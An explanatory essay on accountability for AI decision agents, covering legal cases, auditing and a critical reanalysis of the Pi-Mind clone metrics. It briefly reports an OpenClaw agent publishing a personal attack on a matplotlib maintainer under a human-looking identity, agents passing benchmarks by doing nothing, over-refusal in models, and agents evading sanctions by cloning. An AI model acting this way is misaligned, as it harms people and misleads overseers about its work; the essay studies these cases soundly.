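# Design principles for accountable AI decision agents and how far outsiders can check them

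## Decision agents, accountability and who does the checking

A decision agent is an AI system that makes decisions and carries them out, through software tools or other systems, while people supervise few of the individual decisions. An insurer can use one to settle claims, a bank to grant loans, and an employer to choose which candidates to interview. People who lose money or a job opportunity to such a decision will want to know who answers for it. Several design principles bear on that question. Responsibility means that every decision can be traced to a person or organisation that must answer for it. Resilience means that the agent keeps behaving acceptably under faults and attacks and recovers after failure. Ubiquity means that the same agent works in many processes or places at once. Developers readily declare that their agents follow such principles, but how far anyone else can check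 this depends on who is checking and what they are allowed to see.

### How a decision agent works

An insurer might use an agent to handle claims for water damage. The input for one claim is a form, four photographs and a plumber's invoice for €1,800. The agent's software adds the insurer's standing instructions and passes everything to a model, now usually a large language model, which has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The model produces a plan to look up the policy, compare the invoice with usual prices, and then pay or refuse. For each step it produces a tool call, a structured request that other software executes, such as a query to the policy database or an order to the payment system. The effect is that €1,800 leaves the insurer's account or a letter of refusal goes to the customer. The software also writes a record. The results of tool calls go back to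 the model as new input, so a single claim may take a dozen passes.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) distinguishes transient goals from invariant ones. A transient goal, such as settling a particular claim, ends once the agent reaches it. An invariant goal must hold the whole time; one of Sifakis's examples is a positive bank balance. For the claims agent, an invariant goal might be that no payment above €5,000 goes out without a person's approval.

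In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, a viewpoint paper on software agents, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose that an agent record the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options it considered and took, with justifications, and the observed results. They concede that there may be no provably correct way to decide what is relevant.

Unlike an agent, a classifier only puts an input into a category or gives it a score, and in an advisory system a person decides what to do with the result. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), describes the Wisconsin case State v Loomis, in which a court sentenced an offender partly on the basis of a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The developer treated its scoring method as a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court still found no violation of the offender's rights, in part because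 the score had not been the sole factor in the sentence. A deployer that lets an agent decide alone cannot make that argument, because no person weighs other factors before the decision takes effect.

In daily work the contrast is often weaker. People who use automated advice can come to trust it so much that they neglect other information, a tendency known as automation bias, and a clerk who confirms every score within four seconds adds little judgment. Still, a complainant's lawyer can ask the clerk which factors counted. The Law Commission warns that a model's answer to the same question is not necessarily reliable, because the model generates that answer by the same statistical process as its other output. Errors also have wider consequences when no one checks an output before the system acts on it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which draws on practitioners' views, lists consequences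 ranging from leaks of company data to the irreversible deletion of a database.

### The parties

| Party | Part it plays | In the claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the agent or the model inside it | The AI company that sells the model; the software firm that builds the claims agent on top of it |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work on its own decisions | The insurer |
| Supervisor | Oversees the agent on the deployer's behalf | The head of the claims department |
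| Affected person | Lives with the decision | The customer with the wet ceiling |
| Outside assessor | Checks the agent from outside developer and deployer | An audit firm, a university group, a newspaper |
| Regulator | Enforces public rules, with legal powers | The national insurance authority |

One organisation can fill two of these places, as when a bank builds its own agent. More often, several organisations share one place, and each can blame the others. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* attributes to regulators the view that the deployer, rather than the model's vendor, should bear responsibility. It also reports practitioners' reply that deployers find it difficult to oversee every agent and its decisions. A supervisor can also have what Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, call "nominal responsibility", which means being formally in charge without the authority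 to intervene. A head of claims who can read the agent's decisions but cannot stop a payment is an example.

### Accountability and its neighbours

Cranefield and Oren cite a review that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. Much of the work on AI still starts from the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum can be, for instance, a court, a regulator, an ombudsman or a company's board.

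The arrangement is much older than computers. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all of it in clause 61 of Magna Carta, which made the king of England answerable to twenty-five elected barons in 1215. Any four of them could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, which the barons could enforce by arms. Kun concludes that accountability requires a sanction.

Cranefield and Oren describe the process in three phases: information, debate and judgment. Suppose the customer with the wet ceiling complains to an ombudsman. The insurer hands over the record and its reasons. The ombudsman asks why the agent disregarded the plumber's invoice, and the insurer defends the decision or withdraws it. Then the ombudsman rules. The insurer may face punishment, or it may instead have to correct the decision, pay compensation, or change its procedures to prevent the error from recurring.

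Transparency covers the first phase at most. Cranefield and Oren draw here on the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who asks what an institution's critics can do. If they can only read what the institution publishes, its transparency is rather opaque. If they can also demand answers, new information comes out and a soft form of accountability begins. The hard form requires the power to sanction or compensate. An insurer that publishes its agent's refusal rate every quarter is therefore transparent, but publishing the rate does not by itself make the insurer accountable to anyone.

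Responsibility can mean an obligation to see to a task (the forward-looking sense) or a causal link to something that went wrong (the backward-looking sense). Neither requires a forum to answer to. Cranefield and Oren repeat Melvin Dubnick's example of a bus passenger who leaves a seat empty between two strangers. The passenger is in a way responsible for the strangers' later marriage, but no one will call the passenger to account for it. The forward-looking sense matters more to an agent's designer, because someone has to decide who will answer for the agent's handling of claims before the first one arrives.

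Liability is exposure to consequences under legal rules. It can exist without an explanation, as when an insurer has to pay for wrongfully refusing a claim, whatever its reasons were. A manager may be accountable without being liable, for example when they have to justify a bad month to the board although no law has been broken.

Dignum's older scheme, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2017), proposes accountability, responsibility and transparency as design principles for AI systems that are sensitive to human values. Accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions and actions to users and others the system interacts with. Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by which the system decides. For responsibility, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019) reports Dignum's idea of a chain linking the system's actions to all its stakeholders' decisions,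 while Cranefield and Oren emphasise the duty of developers and users to take responsibility for their systems. Dignum's scheme is useful to builders because it ties each principle to something they can work on, but its definition of accountability includes no sanction. A claims agent that gave a fluent justification for every refusal could satisfy that definition even if no one had the power to overturn its decisions. The same agent would meet only one of the several conditions in Bovens's definition.

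### Can the agent itself be accountable?

If accountability needs an actor who can suffer consequences, the agent cannot be that actor, according to Nguyen and colleagues. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Two of the obstacles they describe are that nobody can sue, fine or imprison an agent, and that it does not understand punishment, so a sanction would not work on it. One interviewee compared this to a dog bite, after which the victim sues the owner, not the dog. Holding the agent to account would then only draw attention away from people.

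In their main example, an agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After the project rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on one of the maintainers. It used a human-looking identity, and for more than a week no one could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

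Courts and legislators have so far also refused to let defendants blame an AI system for acting on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares. A Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called this "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible. California's Civil Code section 1714.46 now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to someone else's fault, so the section does not make them automatically liable.

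*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that penalties for people will fail to prevent some of the harm agents cause, because people delegate to agents to avoid reviewing each decision. Penalties can work on agents whether or not they have feelings, since an agent that competently pursues goals will avoid an action if the penalty would set those goals back. But the law must be able to tell one agent from another, which is hard when agents copy themselves, merge and vanish. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals. It proposes a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run, with its own assets that penalties could take.

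Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, start with an agent that has no identifiable owner, such as one that earns its own server costs and outlives its creator. Maritime law faced a similar problem with distant shipowners. It lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim, which doesn't require anyone to believe the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues would let courts seize an agent's funds or registration in the same way, but they acknowledge that an agent might evade sanctions by cloning itself and acquiring new credentials.

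Part of this disagreement is about law, which can change. Courts fine companies, which feel no remorse either. The Law Commission notes that legal systems have given personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. It lists filling gaps in liability as a reason to do the same with AI, and lists the risk that developers could use such agents as "liability shields" as a reason against. The rest of the disagreement is an empirical question about whether penalising an agent changes what it and its successors do. The argument from incentives depends on stable goals and assets, which agents in ordinary use may not have. An agent that settles claims or screens candidates usually has a known deployer, so the ownerless case seldom arises and liability shields are the more immediate danger. It is therefore sensible to keep accountability for such agents with the people and organisations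 behind them. That requires at least thin identity, which was missing during the week when no one could name the OpenClaw operator.

An agent can still take part in the process without bearing the consequences. Cranefield and Oren imagine rescue robots after an earthquake. A delivery robot arrives late, and its answers to the human operator's questions show that a rule about outdated maps was too lax, so the operator tightens the rule. Later, several drones fail because the same operator had postponed their maintenance without asking a technician. The robots supply accounts throughout, but when the operator's supervisor investigates the drone failures, the operator has to answer for the decision to postpone maintenance.

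### Who checks, and what a check can achieve

A forum can judge only what it knows, so somebody has to examine the agent. The team that built it knows best where the weak spots are, but it is judging its own work. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call this "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit. A second team in the same organisation, such as an internal audit department, may be able to see nearly as much. The value of its findings depends on its power and independence within the company, and a department that reports to the head of product has little of either. An outsider has no product to defend but may not be fully independent, for example if the developer is paying for the work.

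Outsiders who want to check an agent have difficulty getting access to it. Diakopoulos considers black-box access, which is permission to send inputs and observe outputs, the minimum necessary. Some questions, such as whether further training would undo a model's safeguards, require white-box access, which allows inspection of the model's internals. Before an agent goes into use, an outsider usually needs an invitation or a legal right to examine it at all. If the deployer has built on another company's model, the deployer's permission may cover only part of the system.

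Even a good audit does not produce accountability by itself. Kun describes the classic audit study of discrimination, in which two testers who differ clearly in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers compare their treatment across many such pairs. An assessor could similarly send the claims agent 2,000 pairs of invented claims that differ only in the customer's surname. If the agent refuses one group more often, that is an important finding, but it doesn't help customers until someone acts on it. The insurer may dispute the sample or have a contract that keeps the report confidential, and the regulator may lack the staff to read it. Diakopoulos writes that forums have to work to understand and apply audit findings, and that sound methods matter partly because they leave the audited company less room to contest the result.

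Kun compares the accountability process with a seven-stage auditing scheme that other researchers drew from interviews and a review of 435 audit tools. The scheme has no explicit stage for debate between forum and actor, or for changing the AI system afterwards. Its last stages are communication and advocacy, which Kun matches with sanctions. That match is generous, since publicity hurts only a company that has customers or voters to lose. Kun's comparison with cars is more telling, since the law requires manufacturers to let state-approved mechanics inspect their vehicles. Kun thinks neither the law nor the market yet reliably puts that kind of pressure on AI products.

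## Responsibility, resilience and ubiquity as first defined and tested

Golovianko, Gryshko and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible cognitive digital clones as decision-makers*, proposed responsibility, resilience and ubiquity together as design principles for a decision agent they named Pi-Mind. "Pi" stands for "patented intelligence", because they imagine experts one day patenting and selling copies of their own judgment. A Pi-Mind agent, or clone, imitates one particular person, the donor, including that person's biases. The clone is meant to relieve overloaded managers and keep an organisation running when one of them is ill or travelling.

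The four authors evaluated the agent mainly at Kharkiv National University of Radio Electronics in Ukraine, where two of them work, so the evaluation is a self-assessment. They attached a metric to every principle and printed the counts behind most of their university results, so a reader can recompute those results.

### How the authors build a clone

The simpler method is to ask donors what they value. At the university, clones of this kind work inside the TRUST portal, a web platform where staff register their achievements. *Assessment and Decision-Making in Universities* (Semenets, Terziyan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the portal ranks people. Its table has a row for each of about 1,000 staff members and a column for each of about 50 kinds of achievement. The administration gives each kind a weight, and the portal computes everyone's score and sorts the list.

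In the anonymised sample, "Bod" has supervised seven successful dissertations and "Avr" three, but Avr has 5.28 papers to Bod's 1.35 (a co-authored paper counts as a fraction). Avr ranks above Bod for a rector who cares mostly about papers, and below Bod for one who cares mostly about supervision. The clone is little more than the weights a rector gives to each criterion, and anyone who has those weights and the table can check each person's rank by hand.

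Donors cannot always state their rules. A security officer, for example, may find a bag suspicious without knowing why. In such cases the clone is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting its numerical parameters. The donor decides a number of cases, and training fits a boundary between the donor's "yes" and "no" decisions. With few examples, the fitted boundary will differ slightly from the donor's true one, and the clone will disagree with the donor on cases that fall between the two, though ordinary examples seldom do.

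The design therefore adds a second network, the generator, which produces hard cases. The donor and the clone answer each case independently, and the software measures the difference between their answers. Training adjusts the clone to reduce that difference and the generator to increase it. This setup adapts the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake samples while another learns to detect them. Each case also has a label for its context, since a person may decide differently in an emergency.

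The university used only the first method. The authors tested the second in a laboratory, and *Using Cloning-GAN Architecture to Unlock the Secrets of Smart Manufacturing* (Terziyan and Tiihonen, 2024) has since proposed it for factories.

### Four principles, four metrics

The authors named a fourth, more basic principle after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

| Principle | What the clone should do | Metric | Result in the authors' summary |
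|---|---|---|---|
| Turing principle | Deviate as little as possible from the donor in the same or similar situations | Inverse of the difference between the clone's and the donor's decisions on the same inputs | F1 score up from 0.49 to 0.96 at the university; "from 0.92 to 0.995" in the laboratory |
| Responsibility | Take over particular duties and behave in them as the donor would | Share of decision-making duties that the donor delegates | 100% at the university; in the laboratory over 85%, and over 65% under attack |
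| Resilience | Handle emergencies and attacks as the donor would | The Turing metric again, measured in emergencies | F1 score of 0.95 at the university; an increase to 0.7 in the laboratory under attack |
| Ubiquity | Let one person take part in many processes at once | Person-hours saved; number of processes | Over 1,500 hours a year for one procedure; over 1,700 processes |

Golovianko and colleagues base most of this on the Turing principle. They argue that if the clone decides just as the donor would, it acts as responsibly as the donor, who remains morally and legally responsible for the decisions. If it still decides as the donor would under pressure, it is resilient. A trained clone is also easy to copy, so the same person can be present in many processes.

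They chose the F1 score, explained below, because both AI researchers and managers use it, so they could use one measure in all their cases. They also see an advantage in the training method. Training works by reducing the mismatch between clone and donor, so every round also checks the clone against the Turing principle. Training stops when the mismatch approaches zero.

That is a reasonable way to test a copy but a less obvious way to test resilience, because if the donor panics in an emergency, the clone scores best by panicking too. A near-zero mismatch in training also covers only the kinds of cases the generator produced.

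### Staff bonuses, 2016 to 2018

Every year the university raises the bonuses of some academic staff and lowers those of others. In 2016 an award committee decided these changes. From 2017 they were based on a published ranking, which the portal computed with the rector's weights.

The authors treat each award as a yes-or-no decision on whether this person's bonus should go up. A true positive (TP) is a raise that was right and a false positive (FP) a raise that was wrong. A false negative (FN) is a cut for someone who should have had a raise, and a true negative (TN) is a cut that was right. Precision is the share of raises that were right, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of deserved raises that people actually received, TP / (TP + FN). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low. It simplifies to:

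F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

For 2018 this gives 456 / 475, or 0.96. True negatives do not enter the formula at all.

| | 2016, committee | 2017, clone | 2018, clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 105 | 171 | 228 |
| False positives | 195 | 12 | 15 |
| False negatives | 27 | 9 | 4 |
| True negatives | 140 | 175 | 181 |
| All staff in the round | 467 | 367 | 428 |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
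| Recall | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that were right) | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the standard for a "right" award changed after 2016. For 2016, the authors compared the committee's awards with the portal's own ranking and counted a raise as wrong if the person's ranking score had gone down. From 2017 the awards followed the ranking, so by that standard they would have scored close to 1 however good or bad the ranking was. For those years, the authors instead counted as errors only the awards that changed after an appeal.

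The 2016 count of 222 errors included every committee decision that differed from the ranking, while the 2018 count of 19 included only decisions that someone had successfully contested. Nobody knows how many of the committee's 222 decisions would have survived an appeal.

Appeals also caught only errors in the data. The authors say a person's rank changed because some data had been incorrect or because new data turned up. A lecturer whose best work fell under a heading with a low weight had nothing to correct, since the rector's weights were right by definition. Appeals were also unlikely to catch the false positives, because people who receive too much money rarely appeal. The authors attribute the correction of false positives to "social verification", which presumably means that colleagues noticed.

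If, for illustration, only 30% of the staff whom the 2018 round treated wrongly had their cases corrected on appeal, there would have been about 63 errors among the 428 decisions, rather than the 19 known ones. Accuracy would then fall from 0.96 to 0.85, and F1 would be about 0.86 if the hidden errors divided between raises and cuts as the known ones did. Accuracy would fall as far as the committee's 0.52 only if fewer than one error in ten had been corrected on appeal. So the new procedure may well have been better than the old one, and a public ranking with fixed weights does leave less room for favours, but the rise from 0.49 to 0.96 doesn't measure the improvement.

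F1 tends to be higher when positive cases are more common, which explains part of the rise. The paper counts 28% of staff as deserving a raise in 2016 and 54% in 2018. A procedure that raised everyone's bonus would have scored 0.44 in 2016 and 0.70 in 2018.

Semenets and colleagues care about appeals for a different reason. They hold that fairness is subjective, so no employer can build a fair system of rewards. The realistic aim, in their view, is to reduce feelings of injustice by publishing both what people achieved and what they received. On that view, a round with few appeals is a success in itself, because staff accepted it. But the same 19 appeals cannot easily measure both whether staff accepted the results and whether the results were correct.

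None of these figures tests the Turing principle, which requires comparing the clone's and the donor's decisions on the same inputs. The rector could have decided 100 cases without seeing the ranking, and the authors could have counted how often the rector's decisions differed from it. Instead, they compared a committee with a ranking, and later a ranking with the appeals against it. They give no error counts for a third completed round, with 501 staff.

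### Orders in the first week of the pandemic

In March 2020 the university had to move to remote work while its rector was on a business trip. Administrators turned to his 2019 clone. He had it for ordinary business such as the bonus rounds, and its criteria seemed suitable. In three working days, from 12 to 16 March, the university approved 20 orders and issued 31 further instructions.

Golovianko and colleagues sort 60 documents into the same four groups. They count 48 as true positives because the university issued them in time and did not later change or cancel them. Three are false positives because it later changed or cancelled them, two are false negatives because they came late, and seven are true negatives because they remained drafts. The F1 score is 96 / 101, or 0.95.

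That result is less impressive when compared with approving every document. The authors counted 50 of the 60 documents as necessary, so approving all 60 would have produced 50 true positives, ten false positives and an F1 of 0.91. The actual procedure approved three of the ten unnecessary documents.

Correctness is again judged by what happened afterwards. An order counted as right if nobody changed it, though orders can also survive because everyone is too busy to revisit them. Holding back a draft counted as right if nobody approved it later. It is also hard to say how much of the score belongs to the clone. The clone could suggest how to divide resources between on-site and remote work, but that is very different from deciding the wording of 51 documents. The paper describes no comparison with a university that managed the same week without a clone.

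The resilience metric requires the donor's own decisions in the emergency, but the clone was used because the donor, the rector, was absent. He could still have reviewed the 60 documents after his return and marked the ones he would have decided differently. At ten minutes per document, this would have taken ten hours and provided a real measurement of the principle.

### The hours saved

The ubiquity figure comes from recruitment. Members of an academic council used to spend at least ten minutes on each job candidate. With a clone for each member that ranks candidates by that member's weights, the estimated time is one minute, a saving of nine minutes per member for each candidate.

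The university has eight faculty councils of 23 members, each considering an average of 20 candidates a year, and one central council of 48 members, which considers 140. That makes 10,400 pairings of members with candidates and, by their calculation, 1,591 hours a year. The calculation contains a harmless slip, using 0.153 hours for each pairing when nine minutes is 0.15 hours, which would give 1,560 hours a year.

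The saving of 1,591 hours is a projection. The authors report only one completed recruitment cycle, with 23 clones and 18 candidates. At nine minutes per pairing, that cycle saved about 62 hours. Nearly two-thirds of the projected saving comes from the central council, but the completed cycle was at faculty level.

The calculation also leaves out the work of making and maintaining the clones. In the completed cycle, each member saved 2.7 hours, so a member who needed three hours to set weights and check the result lost time that year, although later cycles could make up for it.

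The hours saved don't measure the quality of the decisions, because a council that hired the wrong person every time would save just as many. The nine minutes saved are also time that a council member previously spent looking at a candidate's documents. Skipping this plainly helps an overloaded professor, but the candidate may not consider it a benefit.

The second ubiquity figure, more than 1,700 processes, does not match the metric's definition, which is the number of processes in which a clone takes part simultaneously. The figure is the total number of procedures that more than 500 clones launched on the portal, or three or four per clone over its whole life.

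### Where the laboratory figures come from

The remaining figures in the summary come from an earlier experiment by Golovianko, Gryshko and colleagues (2021), described in *Towards digital cognitive clones for the decision-makers*. They used a conveyor to simulate an airport luggage system. Cameras took 2,198 pictures of trays, where plastic balls and pills represented harmless items and a red heart represented a bomb. Three human experts labelled the pictures as dangerous or not dangerous, and the researchers trained three neural networks to imitate them.

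Here each clone and its donor did decide on the same inputs. They agreed on 92.05%, 99.53% and 95.66% of the test pictures. The second clone agreed with its donor more often (99.53%) than it was right (97.95%), so it must have reproduced some of the donor's mistakes, as the Turing principle requires.

The 2022 summary gives these results as "from 0.92 to 0.995" in a row for F1 scores, directly beneath the university's rise from 0.49 to 0.96. The two figures are the lowest and highest of three agreement rates, not F1 scores, and each rate is for a different pair of clone and expert. A reader will easily mistake them for a second rise.

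For responsibility, the summary cites the experiment as showing that donors delegated over 85% of duties in normal operation and over 65% under attack, but the experiment's results don't include any share of delegated duties. They do include accuracy, and the lowest for a clone was 87.5% in normal operation and 65.5% on tampered pictures. The summary probably reuses these numbers, perhaps on the reasoning that a clone can take over the share of decisions it gets right. If so, the summary reports the same kind of result under two different principles.

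Resilience under attack is 0.7. To test it, the researchers altered the pictures so that the networks would misread them. Alterations designed with knowledge of a network's internals could reduce its accuracy to 0%. The researchers then generated 3,000 artificial pictures and retrained the clones on the 300 hardest. After retraining, the clones' recognition rates for altered pictures rose from 70.05% to 80.05%, from 71% to 75% and from 65.5% to 70%. The human experts' rates changed by two to five points between the two tests, so the two smaller gains could be partly chance.

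The 0.7 is therefore the weakest clone's rate of spotting that someone had tampered with a picture. This is useful, but it does not show whether the tray contains a bomb. Golovianko and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021. They also tried to generate pictures to train the clones on that harder task, but the pictures were too crude to use.

### Does delegation measure responsibility?

At the university, the share of delegated duties was 100%, which the authors say is because the portal stores the donors' value systems. This establishes that the clones were ready to decide, but not that anyone would answer for the decisions.

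Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to decide claims, but the head of claims personally approves the largest fifth of payments. The insurer has then delegated 80% of the duty. If it abolishes this approval, the score rises to 100%, and the customer loses the one person who could have explained a refusal. The metric is therefore a poor guide to responsibility in the sense of a traceable person who must answer for a decision, because it improves when oversight is removed.

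Golovianko and colleagues use "responsibility" in three senses. Taking over a responsibility means doing the task, and this is the only sense that delegation measures. Being responsible means answering for the clone's mistakes. Deciding responsibly means caring about the consequences, and they treat the donor's personal bias, which the clone copies, as a sign of that care.

For the second, they offer a rule. When a user steers a simple digital copy by remote control, the user and the designer share the blame for a serious fault. When a Pi-Mind clone acts by itself, the donor and the designer, whom they assume to be the same person, are to blame and the user is not. The metric makes some sense under this rule. Donors who must answer for every mistake will hand over only what they trust the clone to do, so a high share would at least show that they trust it.

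The rule is hard to apply to the pandemic case, though. Administrators used a clone from one field in another while its donor, the rector, was travelling. Under the rule, he would be responsible for the outcome and the administrators would not, but the paper does not mention whether he had agreed to this use. He was not the designer either. He supplied the weights and other people built the system around them, so each party could blame another with some justification.

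The paper explicitly leaves aside the social and ethical challenges of using clones as decision-makers. It leaves liability, copyright and payment for the use of a clone to separate studies, and donors' emotions and the influence of groups on individual decisions to later research. The agent also needs a digital environment built for agents and connected to the organisation's own systems. Liability is the most serious of these gaps because the principle of responsibility assumes that the donor remains legally responsible.

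### An election with published scores

The most interesting episode for an outside assessor comes from Ukraine, though it has no F1 score. In 2015 the country was setting up an independent agency to oversee the quality of its universities. The news item *Reduction of higher education institutions by the National Agency for Quality Assurance* quotes the education minister at the time as saying that the members would come by quota from state, communal and private universities, students, academies of sciences and employers. A congress of the private institutions had to elect its representatives and used the TRUST portal to do so.

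According to Golovianko and colleagues, a Pi-Mind agent that represented the congress's collective view scored the applications. The portal published the scores so that anyone could check them and the achievements behind them. The congress then tried to push through candidates it had already chosen behind closed doors. VoxUkraine, an independent analytical platform, published a step-by-step comparison with screenshots, showing that the nominees were not the highest-scoring candidates. The ministry annulled the nominations under this pressure.

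The people telling this story developed the agent, so they have an interest in its having been right. A gap between scores and nominations does not prove that the officials chose badly. They may have valued something that a list of registered achievements leaves out, such as independence from the large universities. The annulment also did not lead quickly to a working agency. NAQA's annual report for 2019, *Річний звіт за 2019 рік* (2020), records that the agency could not start work in 2015, became a legal entity in September 2016 and remained blocked until early 2019, for what the report calls various reasons.

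Still, in this episode, unlike in the bonus rounds and the pandemic week, people outside the developer and the congress could compare the agent's choices with the officials', and a ministry had the power to act on the difference. Outsiders could make the comparison because the scores and the achievements behind them were public. If the agent had been a neural network trained on decisions that the donor cannot explain, outsiders could still have seen the gap from published scores, but they could not have worked out from the applications why one candidate ranked above another.

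## Turning a principle into a requirement that an agent can fail

Golovianko and colleagues attached a metric to every principle, but their metric for responsibility would rise if an insurer removed its last human check. Before choosing a metric, somebody has to state what the agent must do, specifically enough that evidence could show it failed. The full procedure is to name the principle, state the harm it should prevent, write a requirement, choose a metric, fix a threshold and a population of cases, and decide which evidence would show whether the agent meets the requirement and who can obtain that evidence.

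In an invented example, a city subsidises households' energy bills and uses an agent to decide 2,000 claims a day. A resident uploads a form and a bill. The agent looks up the household's income in a city register, works out the subsidy, and pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to a caseworker. It may pay up to €500 without approval. The city bought the agent from a software firm because caseworkers, at three minutes a claim, would need 100 hours to decide each day's claims.

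### From a word to a requirement

Social scientists have long had to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) explain that social scientists first narrow everything people mean by the word to an explicit definition, tied to things that someone can observe. They then build an instrument, such as a scoring rule, and measure. AI researchers often skip the definition, so it is unclear exactly what the score measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models. About 78% included a definition of what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested.

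Stating the harm a principle is meant to prevent makes the principle much more specific. "Responsibility" could mean that the finance department can explain overpayments to the council, or that a household whose claim the agent refused in January can find someone able to reverse the refusal. The usual mistake is to describe the harm as the absence of the principle, such as "a lack of accountability", which leaves the principle as vague as before.

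Affected people can help with this step because it needs no statistics. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might object that a proposed definition overlooks the habit of calling them "inspirational". A tenants' association might tell the city that subtenants often have no energy bill in their own name.

A requirement has to be specific enough that evidence could show the agent failed it. "The agent issues no decision without naming an official who can explain it and has the power to reverse it" qualifies, because a single letter without such a name would refute it, whereas no evidence could refute "The agent acts responsibly." People often write requirements about documents instead of the agent's behavior, such as "The city has a responsibility policy," which stays true even if nobody follows the policy.

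Vague adverbs cause similar trouble. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) sets out eight principles for workplace agents, developed at the software company SAP from workshops, earlier literature, a survey and interviews. The paper calls the criteria under each principle measurable, but one of them is that people can easily verify an agent's actions and outputs. An agent can't fail that criterion until somebody specifies who does the verifying and how many minutes it may take.

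### Choosing a metric

Metrics tend to go wrong either by leaving out part of what they should measure or by producing scores that depend on something else. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises these two problems from the work of the psychologist Samuel Messick.

Both happen easily with ready-made metrics. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, catalogue many of these, sorted by traits such as autonomy and interaction with the environment. One of them, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent +1 for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. The index measures skill with tools, which is easier to count than responsibility, so the subsidy agent could score a perfect 1 by always querying the right register even if nobody at the city could explain a single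 refusal.

A metric's name can mislead too. Suppose the software firm offers its model's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, as evidence that the agent treats claimants fairly. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. Part of this may be due to general ability, which helps a model on most tests and which the analysis did not separate out. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

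An agent can also meet a target without doing the job. τ-bench tests customer-service agents with simulated customers of an airline or a shop. To pass a task, the agent must leave the database in the right state and, in some tasks, include a required text in its reply. In some tasks the right state is the one the database started in, so an agent can pass without doing anything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) values the same database check for its "unambiguous success criteria", but an unambiguous rule can still pass an agent that ignored the customer.

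A subsidy agent that refused everyone would never overpay, so the city has to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments. Desai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

Other metrics lose their value once people work towards them. The number of refusals overturned on appeal falls when the agent improves, but also when the city lengthens the appeal form from one page to six. The share of payments above €500 that a caseworker approved can reach 100% if the caseworker approves them all without checking. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends tracking how often people override an agent, because a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. A low rate may also mean that the agent is usually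 right. To tell the two apart, the city could plant some wrong proposals and see how many the caseworker catches.

### Thresholds and cases

Setting a threshold means deciding how much harm to accept. If 99% of decisions must meet a requirement, 20 a day may fail it. For a rule that ordinary software can enforce, such as the €500 limit, the only sensible threshold is zero failures. Where the agent has to weigh evidence, some errors are unavoidable and someone has to choose a figure. They should choose it before seeing the agent's score, or they will tend to set it just below that score.

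The threshold also determines how many cases a check needs. If 1% of decisions fail, a random sample of 300 will contain no failure only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A sample of 300 with no failures therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of decisions fail. If the sample contains one failure, supporting the same claim takes about 475 cases. Such calculations are uncommon. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

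A sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27% relied on such data in part. In their example, a benchmark takes questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's success on these questions is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

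The city's equivalent would be to test the agent on homeowners with tidy bills. Suppose subtenants make 40 claims a day, 2% of the total, and the agent wrongly refuses half of them. That adds one percentage point to the overall error rate, and a random sample of 300 claims would include about six from subtenants. The city will find the problem only if it samples subtenants' claims separately.

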